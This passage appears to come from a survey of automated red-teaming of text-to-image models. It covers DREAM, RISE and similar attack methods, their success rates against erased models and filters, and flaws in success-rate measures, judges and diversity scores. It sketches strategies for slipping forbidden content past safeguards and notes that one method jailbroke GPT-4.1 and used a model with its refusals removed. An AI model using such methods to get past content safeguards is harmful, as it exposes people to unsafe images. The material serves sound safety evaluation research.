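With a weight $\lambda$ on this term, and $E_{\text{align}}$ as the energy from BLIP-2, the full objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\Big[E_{\text{align}}(x) + \lambda E_{\text{div}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log p_\theta(x)\Big].$$

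The penalty makes the writer produce fewer prompts of the most common kinds, so the best solution is generally no longer $q^*$. On CA, the penalty lowered the success rate for sexual content from 90.8% to 76.4% and the average similarity from 0.70 to 0.58. When the trained model writes prompts, a further adjustment increases randomness wherever the most likely next token has already appeared often.

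During training, the penalty compares only the 32 prompts in the current batch, whereas Hong and colleagues' novelty reward also takes earlier prompts into account. A language model could therefore return to the same 32 ideas in every batch without increasing its penalty.

#### Gradients from forward runs

Improving the writer requires knowing how a small change in its weights would affect the objective. The usual method, backpropagation, works backwards through every calculation between the weights and the final score. For DREAM, those calculations include writing the prompt, about 30 denoising steps and the BLIP-2 score. Li and colleagues estimate that each denoising step needs about 2.3 gigabytes of stored intermediate results per image, so a batch of 32 images would need more than two terabytes across all the steps. Some safeguards, such as keyword lists, also have no gradient, because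 a word is either on the list or not.

DREAM avoids the problem by running the system forwards and comparing results. It shifts all the writer's weights slightly in a random direction $\Delta$, measures the objective $\mathcal{L}$ on a batch of prompts, then does the same in the opposite direction. The estimated gradient is

$$g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon\Delta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \epsilon\Delta)}{2\epsilon}\,\Delta,$$

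where $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift. If the objective was lower after the first shift, training moves the weights that way. The calculation uses only the target's replies, so it also works on a black-box system.

A single comparison is noisy because both the writer and the image model are random. DREAM averages four estimates at the start, when the general direction matters most, then soon uses only one. It also carries over part of the earlier estimates. DREAM's version of the technique reached a success rate of 76.0% on CA, compared with 47.7% for the standard version in about the same training time. Each estimate needs two batches of images, so a full run of 300 steps generates about 20,000 images.

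#### Results on erased models

Li and colleagues started from Gemma 2, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, and trained it separately against each target for about 12 hours. They then sampled 1,024 prompts, generated three images for each and used a different classifier from BLIP-2 as the judge. CA, SafeGen and RECE are, like ESD and UCE, versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose developers tried to remove sexual content. These were the success rates for such content:

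| Prompts | No erasure | CA | ESD | UCE | SafeGen | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, written by people | 51.5% | 11.7% | 9.5% | 10.0% | 45.6% | 7.5% |
| ART | 14.9% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| FLIRT | 91.8% | 26.0% | 17.1% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| JailFuzzer | 72.4% | 31.5% | 23.8% | 51.9% | 35.4% | 35.9% |
| DREAM | 92.2% | 76.0% | 72.1% | 89.0% | 81.6% | 91.3% |

FLIRT does as well as DREAM on the unprotected model but much worse on the others. *DREAM* says in its text that all the method's success rates are above 79%, but the figures for CA and ESD are lower. Even so, DREAM's 72.1% on ESD is far above any other method's result on that model. I2P's prompts worked only about 10% of the time on four of the five erased models.

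The comparison with I2P is uneven because I2P's prompts are fixed, whereas DREAM trained a new writer for each target. Li and colleagues also trained a writer on CA and tried its prompts on other models without further training, which helps show how much of DREAM's advantage came from training on each target. The success rate was 57.4% on ESD, 77.4% on UCE and 75.5% on RECE. Most of the advantage therefore remained on models the writer had never trained against, although all of them derive from the same original model. Another 50 training steps raised the rates to 68.5%, 86.3% and 82.9%.

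DREAM also did well against filters. Each of the four filters tested let through between 57.3% and 67.4% of its prompts for sexual content, including the text classifier and the gibberish check that had stopped most token-based attacks. Combining a keyword filter, ESD and the Safety Checker reduced its success rate to 37.3%. An earlier method clearly beat DREAM in only one filter test, on violent content with the text classifier, where JailFuzzer scored 46.4% and DREAM 42.5%.

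### Why DREAM can miss part of the unsafe set

A writer can have a high success rate, meaning that most of its prompts are unsafe, without producing most kinds of unsafe prompt. DREAM's version of the KL divergence puts much more weight on whether the prompts are unsafe than on how many kinds they cover. It is an average over $p_\theta$, the prompts the writer produces, so it rises steeply when the writer gives high probability to prompts that are unlikely under $q^*$. Prompts the writer never produces add nothing to the average, even if they are likely under $q^*$.

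Suppose a provider forbids cats, and 99% of $q^*$ lies on prompts that describe a cat in some way. The other 1% lies on prompts that only imply one, such as the saucer of milk on the farmhouse doorstep. Now take a writer that reproduces the first group perfectly and never writes the second. If the first group has a share $m$ of the probability in $q^*$, the writer gives each prompt in it the probability $q^*(x)/m$. The divergence is then

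$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,q^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{q^*(x)/m}{q^*(x)}\right] = \log\frac{1}{m}.$$

With $m = 0.99$, the divergence is about 0.01, which is an almost perfect score even though the writer has missed an entire kind of failure. If it missed half of $q^*$, the divergence would still be only 0.69.

The opposite divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$, averages over $q^*$ and becomes infinite if the writer gives zero probability to anything that $q^*$ includes, so minimizing it would force the writer to cover all of $q^*$. But calculating it requires a representative sample of unsafe prompts from $q^*$, and testers who had one would have little need for DREAM. They could use an existing dataset, but the writer would then learn to reproduce that dataset, including its gaps.

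In theory, DREAM's divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the writer matches $q^*$ everywhere, and the entropy and diversity terms push the writer in that direction. But training is a noisy search that learns only from prompts the writer produces. If none of those prompts mentions a farmhouse, training never gets a picture of a farmhouse cat that could lower the energy. Li and colleagues also assume that the best weights lie close to those of the original language model, so subjects that rarely appeared in Gemma's output before training may remain rare.

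Sampling also limits coverage, because a set of 1,024 prompts will usually miss a kind of prompt that makes up only one in 10,000 of the language model's outputs. A larger sample would be more likely to include these rare kinds, but not kinds the language model never learned to produce.

### Searching over strategies

Kharlapenko and colleagues argue that many trained attackers succeed mainly because people gave them good starting prompts. One example is RPG-RT, a 2025 method that trains a separate language model to write prompts for each target. They found that its successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined parts of its human-written starting prompts. When they gave it simpler starting prompts, some more explicit and some less, it never succeeded.

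Their own method, RISE, searches over strategies, which are general written instructions for turning a scene into a prompt. In the balloon example, a strategy might be to show how people behave around an object without mentioning it. That strategy could produce prompts about the children with strings at a fair, guests looking up at a birthday party, or a seller at a parade. These prompts share few words, so a search that edited one of them would be unlikely to find the others.

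A language model revises a strategy, uses the new version to write prompts for several scenes, and receives the judge's scores. It then revises the strategies that score well. Several groups of strategies develop in parallel, with occasional exchanges between them. No model's weights change. People supply a definition of the forbidden content and three to five one-sentence scenes, which don't have to produce anything unsafe themselves.

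In a small test on FLUX.2, RISE's success rate was 2.87% when it scored each strategy by its five best prompts and 0.92% when it used the average. The average worked badly because almost all prompts fail against strong safeguards. In a separate test, applying the same evolutionary search directly to prompts cut the success rate several-fold, which is good evidence that the strategies matter. RISE's prompts differed more from their starting material than RPG-RT's did. On three commercial systems, human reviewers judged that up to 13% of RISE's prompts for nudity succeeded.

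However, RISE searches for strategies that work, and nothing in its design pushes it to find all of them. In its second stage, it stops changing the strategies, keeps the top five and uses whichever performs best for most of its prompts. This is a sensible way to find many unsafe images on a limited budget, but the resulting prompts rely on at most five strategies, even though their details may vary widely.

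### Limits set by the writer and the reward

A language model can help with a search only if it doesn't refuse to write the prompts. *ART* set out to generate training instructions with a language model, but GPT-4 and most of the others it tried refused, so it used Llama 3. RISE uses a version of the open model Qwen3 with its refusals removed. Even this model produced too few useful prompts for graphic violence and self-injury on DALL·E 3. After jailbreaking GPT-4.1 and using it instead, RISE found violations in both categories. With only the Qwen3 results, DALL·E 3 would have looked safer in these categories than it was.

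Writer models also favour certain kinds of prompts. For sexual content, ART's writer model tended to use names from Greek mythology and the Bible, which helped its prompts pass as harmless. A filter that recognised these names would stop many of those prompts but would not cover other indirect references. DREAM's writer model begins with example prompts from older collections, including I2P, so its search starts from subjects that people had already explored.

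The reward limits all these methods, because it can only guide a search towards pictures that the scoring system recognises as harmful. DREAM needs a description of each harm in advance. Li and colleagues trained prompt-writing models for six further themes, such as hate and self-harm, and got success rates between 87.8% and 94.7%, but someone had to think of each theme first. If a picture insults a group in a way that BLIP-2 doesn't match to the description, the model gets no reward for it and the search moves elsewhere. Several participants in Adversarial Nibbler reported stereotypes that the raters did not recognise, and a classifier that missed the same stereotypes would steer an automated search away from them.

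Rewards can also lead a search to things that aren't harmful. Hong and colleagues used their method on LLaMA 2, a chat model with safety training, and reported 196 prompts that led to toxic replies. In one example, the prompt asked what a child can do for a parent, and the model replied that children cannot provide any form of support. The classifier gave this reply an 85% chance of being toxic. In another, the model denied that college football was a real activity. Both replies are absurd, but few people would call them toxic. The novelty reward had led the prompt-writing model to a new kind of prompt that exposed a weakness in the classifier.

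## When does an attack count as a success, and who decides?

When a classifier labels a harmless output toxic, it misdirects the search for attacks and inflates the published results. Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as unsafe. Two papers can report very different rates for the same attack if they define an attempt differently or use different judges.

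### What counts as one attempt

Suppose a tester has $M$ prompts and generates $N$ images from each. Let $J_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge counts image $j$ from prompt $i$ as unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The ASR per image is the share of all images that the judge counts as unsafe:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}.$$

The ASR per prompt with $N$ tries is the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image:

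$$\text{ASR}_N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_{j} J_{ij}.$$

With one image per prompt, these are the same number, and papers often call it simply the ASR per prompt. With more images they separate quickly. If each image from a prompt has an independent chance $p$ of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe image in $N$ tries is $1-(1-p)^N$:

| Chance per image | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
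|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

If one successful image is enough for a prompt to count as a success, a prompt with a 5% chance per image succeeds 14% of the time with three tries and 40% with ten, even though the prompt and target system are the same.

The formula holds for a single prompt, but when applied to the average rate for a set of prompts, it gives only an upper limit. For example, two sets could both give unsafe images 5% of the time. In one, every prompt has a 5% chance, so with ten tries each, about 40% of prompts give at least one unsafe image. In the other, one prompt in twenty always gives an unsafe image and the rest never do, so the share stays at 5% however many images the tester generates. Real sets lie somewhere between these two cases.

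*ART* reports a 48.6% success rate for its sexual prompts, allowing five images per prompt, while Li and colleagues report 14.9% for ART's sexual prompts, allowing three. With the same prompts and judge, two more images per prompt could have raised the 14.9% to 23.6% at most, so most of the gap must come from something else, such as the judges.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in research on language models. They point out that an "attack success rate" usually measures the share of goals an attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. In one published comparison, Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. For each harmful request, Generation Exploitation generated 392 replies and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of being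 harmful, a set of 392 would contain at least one harmful reply about 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested 160 plain requests with no attack. They sent each one to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times, with a setting that made its replies highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports success over many tries should first show that the attack beats repeating the plain request. For image models, the equivalent check is to run the starting prompt with as many random seeds as the attack used.

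Which success rate to use depends on the risk. Someone determined to get a forbidden picture can keep generating until one appears, so how often at least one of many tries succeeds is a good measure of that risk. The rate per image is more relevant to someone who asks for one picture and doesn't want it to be unsafe.

Some papers count a prompt as a success as soon as it gets past a filter, which can overstate the harm. In one test of AdvPIE, Ma and colleagues found that 54.8% of its prompts passed a text filter, but only 37.7% both passed and produced an image that a judge flagged.

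### What automated judges can recognise

People can't check every image in a search that generates tens of thousands, so researchers rely on automated judges. Four kinds are common:

| Judge | How it works | What it learned from | Harms it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | A neural network trained from scratch to detect nudity | Real photographs | Nudity only |
| Q16 | Compares the image's CLIP embedding with two learned embeddings, one for acceptable and one for inappropriate content | Real photographs | Inappropriate content in general, with no category |
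| Multi-headed Safety Classifier | Feeds the image's CLIP embedding to a separate small classifier for each harm | AI-generated images | Sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content |
| Vision-language model | Answers a written question about the image | Images and text of many kinds | Whatever the question describes |

NudeNet gives a confidence score, and the tester chooses the cut-off. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses 0.6 and adds Q16 as a second check. NudeNet can't detect harms such as gore or hate symbols at any cut-off.

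Researchers designed Q16 to help people find inappropriate pictures in large training sets. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), which introduced it, leaves separate categories of harm to future work and says it is hard to tell why Q16 flags a picture. For DREAM, Li and colleagues used the Multi-headed Safety Classifier to detect sexual and violent content, but it doesn't cover all the other themes they tested, so they used Q16 for those. In DREAM's 92.6% success rate for hate, a success therefore means that Q16 flagged at least one of three images as inappropriate. DREAM's reward pushes the search towards hateful pictures, but a gruesome picture with nothing hateful in it could still have counted.

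Vision-language models are the most flexible judges, but their verdicts depend on how the tester uses them. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used three instructions. One asked whether the image was safe, another added a definition of the harm, and the last also told the model to forget its own definition. The answers were often long and indirect, so the researchers trained another language model to sort them into safe, unsafe and uncertain. Even a model built for moderation can get different scores on the same benchmark. Google's ShieldGemma 2 has a published score of 64.2% on *UnsafeBench*'s sexual images, but *KidsNanny* (2026) measured 76.7% and suggests that the cut-off, the wording of the instructions or the choice of test images could explain the difference.

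*UnsafeBench* contains about 10,000 real and AI-generated images, which three of its authors labelled using 11 categories of harm. Qu and colleagues tested eight judges and scored them with F1, which counts both missed images and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The average score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, did best overall but missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. Judges trained only on real photographs, including NudeNet, did worse on AI-generated images, partly because these more often show unsafe content in an artistic style. This is a serious weakness in a judge for image models, because asking for a painting or sculpture is an obvious way to disguise a request.

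Adding more judges helps less when they all rely on the same image encoder. Q16, the Multi-headed Safety Classifier and Stable Diffusion's image filter all take CLIP embeddings as input, so if CLIP represents an unsafe picture badly, all three may miss it.

### Checking the judges against people

Kharlapenko and colleagues checked several judges against about 1,300 images that people had labelled. The annotators marked each image as no more than a weak violation, a borderline case or an explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as unsafe. A judge's precision is the share of the images it flags that are really unsafe. Its recall is the share of the unsafe images that it flags. These were the results for nudity on DALL·E 3 and on Leonardo.ai, another commercial generator:

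| Judge | DALL·E 3: precision | DALL·E 3: recall | Leonardo.ai: precision | Leonardo.ai: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Q16 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| InternVL2, an open vision-language model | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written criteria | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The DALL·E 3 set had 189 images, 53 of them explicit. NudeNet's figures imply that it found about 4 of the 53 and wrongly flagged 2 others. InternVL2 found about 42, but it also flagged about 78 of the 136 non-explicit images.

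Chouldechova and colleagues give an equation for how such errors change a success rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, $r$ the judge's recall, and $f$ the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. With one output per prompt, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = r\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

The counts above give NudeNet an $r$ of about 0.08 and an $f$ of about 0.015, and InternVL2 an $r$ of about 0.79 and an $f$ of about 0.57. If an attack really succeeded 10% of the time and these rates held, its measured success rate would be about 2% with NudeNet and about 60% with InternVL2. An attack that never succeeded would still have a measured success rate of 57% with InternVL2. The gap between the two classifiers would probably be smaller on ordinary output, because Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately included many images that their own judge had scored highly, and near-misses cause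 more false alarms.

It is possible to work backwards from a reported rate to the true one:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{r - f}.$$

This correction works poorly when $r$ and $f$ are close. For InternVL2 the difference is only 0.22, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of about 4.5 points in the corrected rate.

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every system, because the judge's errors can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge tends to miss harmful output from the first system and raise false alarms on the second, it may report 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happens in practice with NudeNet, which would find about seven times as many explicit images on Leonardo.ai as on DALL·E 3 if both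 produced them equally often. A likely reason is that DALL·E 3's safeguards had already removed the easily detected kinds of images, leaving ones that NudeNet also misses.

For other harms, high recall can be meaningless. On 79 images from GPT-Image-2, Q16 flagged all 20 that showed graphic violence, but its precision was 0.28, so it flagged roughly 71 of the 79. NudeNet flagged none of the 20 violent images.

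Even the results from Gemini, the best judge in the table, depend heavily on the cut-off. On a set of 582 sexual-content images, a cut-off of 0.7 gave a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.84. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 increased precision to 0.95 but reduced recall to 0.39. Some other commercial models failed to score many of the images. GPT-4.1 refused to score 242, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error for 261. A tester who counted refusals as "safe" would get a misleadingly low attack success rate from either model.

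Kharlapenko and colleagues use Gemini to guide the search and have people confirm the main results. In RISE's best run on DALL·E 3, Gemini counted 24.4% of prompts as successes, but people confirmed only 13.3%.

#### Who labelled the images

Members of the research team labelled the images with minimal guidance and no detailed rubric. They had an interest in the outcome, because the labels support both the claim that earlier attacks had failed and the success rates of their own method. They also chose to count borderline images as safe, which lowers the precision of judges designed to flag partial nudity. NudeNet's low recall is harder to attribute to that choice, because the annotators considered the images it missed explicit.

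The sample may also overstate Gemini's performance. The main nudity set included extra images that Gemini had scored highly, so unsafe images that it had scored low were less likely to be included and counted as errors.

The annotators often disagreed. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For nudity, kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57 depending on the target system, similar to the 0.47 for *UnsafeBench*. For other harms on DALL·E 3, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. Some of the disagreement comes from context, because a red liquid might be blood or paint depending on what surrounds it. Since agreement on hate was so low, a judge's "errors" on hateful images partly reflect who labelled them.

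### High scores without unsafe images

The consequences are larger when a judge also supplies the reward for a search. A program that learns to maximise a score may find ways to raise it without achieving what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three earlier attacks with the kind of judge each had originally used, then scored the same output again with Gemini:

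| Attack | Target | Success by the attack's own judge | Success by the calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | FLUX.2 with a lenient filter | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI-style attack | FLUX.2 with a lenient filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

FGPI is a 2025 method that trains an attacker on feedback about its earlier prompts. Its code was not public, so Kharlapenko and colleagues built an imitation from the published description.

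The last row exaggerates the fall, because 52% is a share of prompts and 0.3% is a share of images. Three images can come from at most three prompts, so the comparable figure is at most 9% of the 33 prompts, which is still a steep drop. Gemini's mistakes are unlikely to explain it, since Gemini detected 70% of the explicit images in the DALL·E 3 test.

Changing the reward gave the clearest evidence that it had been at fault. When Gemini provided the reward during training, the share of unsafe images rose from 0% to 13.0% for the curiosity-driven attack, from 2.9% to 8.3% for the FGPI-style attack and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. The attacks could therefore find more real violations than they had with their original judges. The researchers first had to revise Gemini's written criteria repeatedly, because the search in pilot runs had found harmless images that scored well.

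#### What a blind judge hides

The equation for judge errors also applies to a single kind of prompt. If its images are unsafe with probability $p$, its average reward is $rp + f(1-p)$, where $r$ and $f$ are now the judge's recall and false-alarm rate for that kind of image. Suppose a provider forbids balloons and the judge is a balloon detector trained on photographs. It mistakes every round red kite for a balloon, so $f = 1$ for kites, and it misses every balloon in a mosaic, so $r = 0$ for mosaics. The search will produce kites, because a prompt that always gives a harmless kite gets the full reward, while a prompt that always gives a forbidden mosaic balloon gets none.

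A judge's misses harm coverage more when they are systematic than when they are random. If a judge missed nine in ten unsafe images at random, the search would be slower, but every kind of unsafe prompt would still sometimes earn a reward. A judge that always misses unsafe mosaics will never reward the prompts that produce them, however long the search runs. If the same judge scores the final results, they won't show the gap. The artistic images in *UnsafeBench* suggest that real judges' misses are at least partly systematic.

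Using a different judge for the final score than for the search, as Li and colleagues did with DREAM, helps detect false successes such as the kites. It doesn't help find the mosaics, because the search never learned to produce them.

### One attack, several verdicts

Ma and colleagues scored AdvPIE with three automated judges and also carried out a study with people. In the automated tests, an attempt succeeded if the prompt passed OpenAI's text moderation and the judge flagged at least one of three images. On FLUX, the judges gave these success rates:

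| Attack | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | Google SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 43.8% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| FLIRT | 49.3% | 40.5% | 0.9% |
| AdvPIE | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% |

Gemma 3 and LLaVA Guard are vision-language models, while SafeSearch is a commercial moderation service. Ma and colleagues attribute SafeSearch's low figures to its narrow range, mainly adult and violent content, and its tendency not to flag images. The test covered 11 categories of harm, so a narrow range would lower the total. But range can't be the whole explanation, because on sexual content alone, with a different target model, AdvPIE's success rate was 37.7% when judged by Gemma and 3.5% when judged by SafeSearch.

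Gemma also guided AdvPIE's search, so the attack could have learned to exploit Gemma's particular mistakes. AdvPIE's success rate was nine points lower with LLaVA Guard, which had no part in the search. But ART's rate fell by twelve points between the same two judges, so AdvPIE's drop alone is not a sign of reward hacking.

In the human study, three trained annotators reviewed 3,520 pairs of prompt and image across four attacks and four target models. After discussing examples to agree on a standard, they judged whether each prompt looked harmless and whether its image was harmful. For AdvPIE on FLUX, the success rate was 2% if all three had to agree, 11% if a majority had to, and 37% if one annotator's judgement was enough.

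These rates are for single images, whereas the automated rates allow three tries. If the pairs were a fair sample, a rate of 11% per image could rise to at most 30% with three tries, still well below Gemma's 58.7%. The 37% rate could rise to as much as 75%. So the two vision-language judges appear stricter than a typical annotator, but perhaps no stricter than the most sensitive of the three annotators.

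AdvPIE ranked first on FLUX by all of these measures, which is fairly strong evidence that it outperforms the other attacks. Its success rate is much less certain. Ma and colleagues conclude that its prompts "reliably elicit harmful visual content", but the annotators unanimously counted the result as a success only one time in fifty, which is not reliable in any ordinary sense.

### Whose judgement counts

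Three annotators are too few to show whether people disagree at random or because of who they are. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people to rate 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler. They recruited roughly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by gender, three age ranges and five ethnicities. About 30 people rated each pair on a five-point scale, for how harmful they found it and how harmful others might find it.

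Overall inter-rater reliability was 0.24, where 1 means complete agreement. The researchers chose pairs on which Adversarial Nibbler's original raters were split, so agreement on a random set would probably be higher.

Broad groups differed modestly in their harm scores. The probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gaps by gender and ethnicity narrowed when raters estimated how harmful others would find the image. Combining characteristics revealed more differences. The youngest Black raters agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else.

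To see whether this would change the result of a safety test, Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. They counted the pairs that a panel from one group would probably call unsafe and a panel of everybody else would probably call safe. For South Asian, Latinx and Black panels, there were 24 to 28 such pairs among the 450 about bias. The choice of panel would therefore reverse the verdict on about one bias pair in twenty, a larger share than the success rate of some attacks.

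The study also compared its raters with three standard judges: Adversarial Nibbler's raters, who had training in safety policy, and the automated judges LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. Two judges can report almost the same failure rate while flagging largely different images. The policy raters called 24% of the pairs unsafe and ShieldGemma flagged 25%, but all three judges agreed on only 88 unsafe pairs out of 1,000, including 16 about bias.

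All three often passed bias pairs that the diverse raters considered harmful. In Adversarial Nibbler, the policy raters rejected almost all the stereotypes that participants reported, which left open whether they had missed real ones. Rastogi and colleagues' results make that more likely, but their study can't separate the effect of policy training from that of background, because nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics.

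A language model that imitates different groups could be a cheap substitute for a large panel. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Gemma. With only the rating instructions, its scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.02). The correlation rose to 0.23 when the instructions also specified which group to represent, and adding examples of human ratings didn't raise it further.

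## Do diversity scores show coverage?

Thousands of successful prompts may all exploit the same weakness. Papers therefore usually report how varied the prompts are as well as how often they succeed, and some treat variety as evidence of coverage. Li and colleagues, for example, conclude from DREAM's diversity scores that it explores a "broader and more varied region of the prompt space" than earlier methods. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on what they measure.

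### Five measures of variety

The share of unique prompts, which Mehrabi and colleagues reported for FLIRT, counts two prompts as different even if only one word has changed.

Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in a collection share phrases. It is based on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses other prompts from the same collection as the references, so a low score means the prompts share few phrases. *ART* reports one minus the average Self-BLEU, so a higher number means fewer shared phrases.

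Mean cosine similarity compares meanings by averaging the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of prompts in the set.

Entropy measures how evenly a set spreads over labels such as places or topics. If a share $p_k$ of the prompts has label $k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

and $2^H$ is the effective number of labels, meaning the number of equally common labels that would have the same entropy. If one label covers 80% of a set and four others cover 5% each, the effective number is about 2.2. On this scale, Seed2Harvest's 535 place names are equivalent to about 179 equally common ones.

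The last measure is a count of distinct strategies. It requires a person or a language model to decide which trick each prompt uses.

The first four measures can all give excellent scores to a set that relies on a single trick. Suppose a provider forbids balloons and a tester finds four prompts that produce them anyway:

- children at a fair, strings tied to their wrists
- birthday guests reaching for ribbons near the ceiling
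- parade vendor with helium tank
- one circus clown twisting long rubber into dachshunds

| Measure | These four prompts | Most varied result possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unique prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Self-BLEU | 0 | 0 |
| Mean cosine similarity, if the embedding only counts words | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of the settings | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Distinct strategies | 1 | 4 |

No two prompts share a word, but all four describe what surrounds a balloon without naming the balloon. A modern sentence encoder would detect some shared meaning and give a similarity above 0, but that score would still depend mainly on the subject of each prompt rather than on the trick of leaving the balloon unnamed.

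Nearly identical prompts can also exploit different weaknesses. "A red baloon over a fair" relies on a misspelling, while "a fair with no red balloon over it" relies on the model ignoring the word "no". In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of research on language models, where word overlap and embedding distance may not capture a change of strategy.

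### What the published scores reflect

Li and colleagues measured mean similarity for many sets of prompts with one encoder. For sexual content on plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, the results included:

| Prompts | Mean similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 0.48 | 14.9% |
| I2P, written by people | 0.49 | 51.5% |
| DREAM | 0.50 | 92.2% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 0.52 | 83.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.63 | 91.0% |
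| FLIRT | 0.77 | 91.8% |

DREAM's prompts were about as varied as I2P's and succeeded far more often. DREAM's similarity ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on the erased models. Thirty volunteers rated samples of 30 prompts for variety of wording, structure and meaning, and scored DREAM's about as highly as the human-written ones. This is good evidence that DREAM's prompts are not simply repetitive. However, if a kind of prompt makes up 1% of the output, there is about a 74% chance that a sample of 30 will not include it.

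The averages include failed prompts. ART has the lowest similarity in the table, but about 85% of its prompts produced no images the judge counted as unsafe, so its score mostly measures how varied its failed prompts were. When Li and colleagues put a text filter in front of the model, FLIRT's similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and its success rate fell from 91.8% to 8.5%. FLIRT probably repeats itself less when it has not found a formula that works, so a falling similarity score can be a sign that a search is failing.

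Variety can also come from the starting prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk adds a few tokens to prompts from I2P, so most of its variety comes from those prompts rather than from its search. *ART* left a method called Groot out of its diversity comparison because Groot's variety also depended on starting prompts, which Groot's developers had supplied.

Some attacks train on the same measures later used to score their diversity. When Hong and colleagues tested their novelty rewards on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the prompts had better Self-BLEU and embedding scores than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, with comparable success. But the rewards penalise shared word sequences and similar embeddings, so the better scores show mainly that the training worked. DREAM also trains against embedding similarity, though Li and colleagues used a different encoder for the final score.

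Kharlapenko and colleagues used similarity to measure how far an attack moves from its starting material. They ran RPG-RT from 33 starting prompts, with about 5,000 calls to the target system, and compared prompts that shared a starting prompt. The average similarity was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for RISE's prompts for the same scene with a similar budget. RISE also produced 17.9 distinct pairs of adjacent words per attempt, compared with 5.8 for RPG-RT. These results support their finding that RPG-RT mostly recombines the material people gave it.

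In the same experiment, RISE prompts that shared both a scene and a strategy had an average similarity of 0.64, well below RPG-RT's 0.81. As in the balloon example, one strategy applied to one scene can produce prompts that look fairly varied. These figures can't be compared with DREAM's 0.50, which is an average over a whole collection rather than over prompts with a common origin.

### Counting strategies directly

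*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen et al., 2024) comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know. It compares the strategies of earlier attacks with those of the paper's own method, ICER, which learns from its stored successes. A separate language model, Llama 3 70B, compared each failed starting prompt with its successful rewrite and labelled the strategy that made it work.

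| Attack | Strategies found | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| P4D | 4 | 2.21 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 5 | 2.56 |
| FLIRT | 5 | 2.38 |
| ICER with fixed examples | 2 | 1.61 |
| ICER with stored successes | 7 | 5.41 |

The plain counts make the older attacks look closer to ICER than they were, because most of their successes fell under one or two labels. The comparison between the two versions of ICER is the most informative, because only one lets the language model learn from earlier successes. The labels are less certain because they come from one language model, and another might merge two of the seven strategies or split one.

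ICER accepts a rewritten prompt only if the new image stays close to the image from the starting prompt. Its prompts can therefore use seven strategies and still produce only the scenes that people had described in I2P.

### The missing denominator

All these scores describe the prompts a test found, but coverage also depends on how much there was to find. Suppose one system has seven kinds of failure and another has 700. An attack that finds the same seven on both will get identical diversity scores, although it has found all of the first system's kinds of failure and only 1% of the second's.

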